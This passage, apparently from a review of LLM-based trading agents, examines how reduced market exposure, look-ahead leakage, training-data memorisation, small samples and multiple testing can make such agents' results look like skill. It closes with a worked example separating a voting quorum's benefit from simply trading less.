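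Some of the systems rarely traded. TradeAgent answered "hold" on most days. The DeepFundAgent vote took so few positions in Bitcoin that its returns varied by only 1.3% a year, compared with 30% for Bitcoin itself. It lost 0.5% and never fell further than that, while Bitcoin gained 0.7% but had a drawdown of 12%. Doing nothing limited the losses here, but the few trades the group made lost money overall.

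Larger live tests in 2026 were also discouraging. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two groups of agents. In the first, a Qwen model traded users' cryptocurrency in 3,505 accounts for 21 days. The second traded mostly simulated money from June to August. Neither group showed any ability to predict price movements, and the second lost money.

*Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that gained 13.5% on Tesla in less than seven weeks while the share price fell 14.7%. It finished first among the competition's entries. However, if the arena still scored a "sell" answer as a bet on a fall, as it did in 2025, an agent that answered "sell" every day would have gained a similar amount.

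### Smaller losses or less money at risk?

A firm that keeps half of its money in cash loses about half as much as a fully invested firm when the market falls. Wang shows how easily this can be mistaken for skill. In tests on past US data, six models kept an average of 57% of their money in stocks in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020. All six lost less than the market's 18.6% in 2022 because they held less stock. In the crash of 2020, they cut their share in stocks from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its low. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42% in stocks.

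Wang also calculated how much of each return came from exposure to the market and to broad investment styles, such as buying shares in fast-growing companies. The rest of the return, called alpha, measures skill at choosing shares. Chance could explain the alpha in each of the 91 runs, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year.

In another experiment, Wang compared four risk rules with a simple instruction to keep a fixed proportion of the money in cash. The rules were to limit the size of each position, hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, sell any share that had fallen 8%, and favour shares above their long-term average price. The table shows how much each prompt changed GPT-5.6 Luna's results, in percentage points.

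| Prompt | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return in 2022 | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four risk rules | −28 | −8.0 | +12.6 | −25.5 |
| Keep 30% in cash | −37 | −12.7 | +11.9 | −21.4 |
| Keep 50% in cash | −50 | −18.4 | +24.3 | −24.8 |

The fixed cash reserves had much the same effect as the four rules. All three prompts helped in a falling market and hurt in a recovering one, and none improved the choice of shares. This experiment used one model and two runs per period, so the individual figures are uncertain.

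*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison between a portfolio whose cash share depended on a language model's view of the economy and one that always held 5% in cash. The model's advice barely changed from day to day and amounted to holding 5% in cash, and the two portfolios earned about the same return. The paper's simulated account, which ran on fixed rules without a language model, gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. Its drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund.

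A group can also lose less by trading less, even if its choices are no better. Arora and Malpani told GPT-4.1-nano to trade only when it found a clear advantage. It placed 603 orders across four events and lost 2.77% of its money. An agent that traded at random placed 45 orders and lost 0.13%. The random agent lost less overall because it bought far fewer contracts, but it lost slightly more per contract, about 6.2 cents compared with 5.3.

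### Why trading results can mislead

Tests on past prices can mistakenly use information that wasn't available at the time. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the test matched news to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But companies often publish results after the market closes, so the rule was trading on news before it was published. When it could trade only after the news came out, it lost 0.07% per trade.

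A model may also remember the period from its training. Given only company names and dates, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training ended. Showing it the real names did not improve its forecasts in this case, but such memories might have more effect with other models or prompts.

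Live tests avoid these leaks, but they are usually short. If a panel makes 50 independent trades and 30 succeed, its success rate is 60%, but its true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A firm that needs more than 60% can't tell from this record whether to continue. Chance also affects longer tests. In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

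Many studies also leave out basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems, of which only 47 included explicit transaction costs. Fifty used earlier data for development and later data for testing, and 48 had some protection against survivorship bias, which arises when a test includes only companies that did well enough to survive. In Wang's data, 56 companies that are large today returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund, so almost any rule for buying from among those companies would have looked good.

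Trying many rules on the same data can also make a worthless rule look successful. If a firm runs independent tests of 20 worthless voting rules, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Checking the chosen rule on new trades helps, but it may not be enough when the market changes. A firm that set its cash reserve using results from 2022 would have chosen a large one, which would have cost it more than 20 percentage points in a recovery like that of 2020. Conformal guarantees can also fail when the market changes.

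### How to isolate the effect of doing nothing

A fair test would use the same votes on the same days and compare the quorum with a rule that makes the same number of trades at random. Suppose a panel's majority recommends 200 trades and is right on 104, while a stricter quorum allows 80 of them and is right on 44. Each trade gains or loses 1%, with costs of 0.2%, and the totals are percentages of one trade's stake.

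| Rule | Trades | Right | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 200 | 104 (52%) | −32.0% |
| Pick 80 of the majority's trades at random | 80 | 41.6 on average (52%) | −12.8% |
| Use the stricter quorum | 80 | 44 (55%) | −8.0% |

The quorum reduces the loss by 24 points, of which 19.2 come from trading less and only 4.8 from choosing which trades to refuse. It still loses money because its success rate is below the 60% threshold.

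Even the 4.8 points could be luck, since a random selection of 80 trades would include at least 44 right ones more than a quarter of the time. With ten times as many trades and the same percentages, a random selection would do as well less than 2% of the time.

The random selection should also match the quorum's trades in size, direction and holding time. Otherwise, one rule could still have more money at risk than the other. Another control would make all 200 trades at 40% of their normal size. In this example it would also lose 12.8%, so a firm could get most of the quorum's protection just by making smaller trades.
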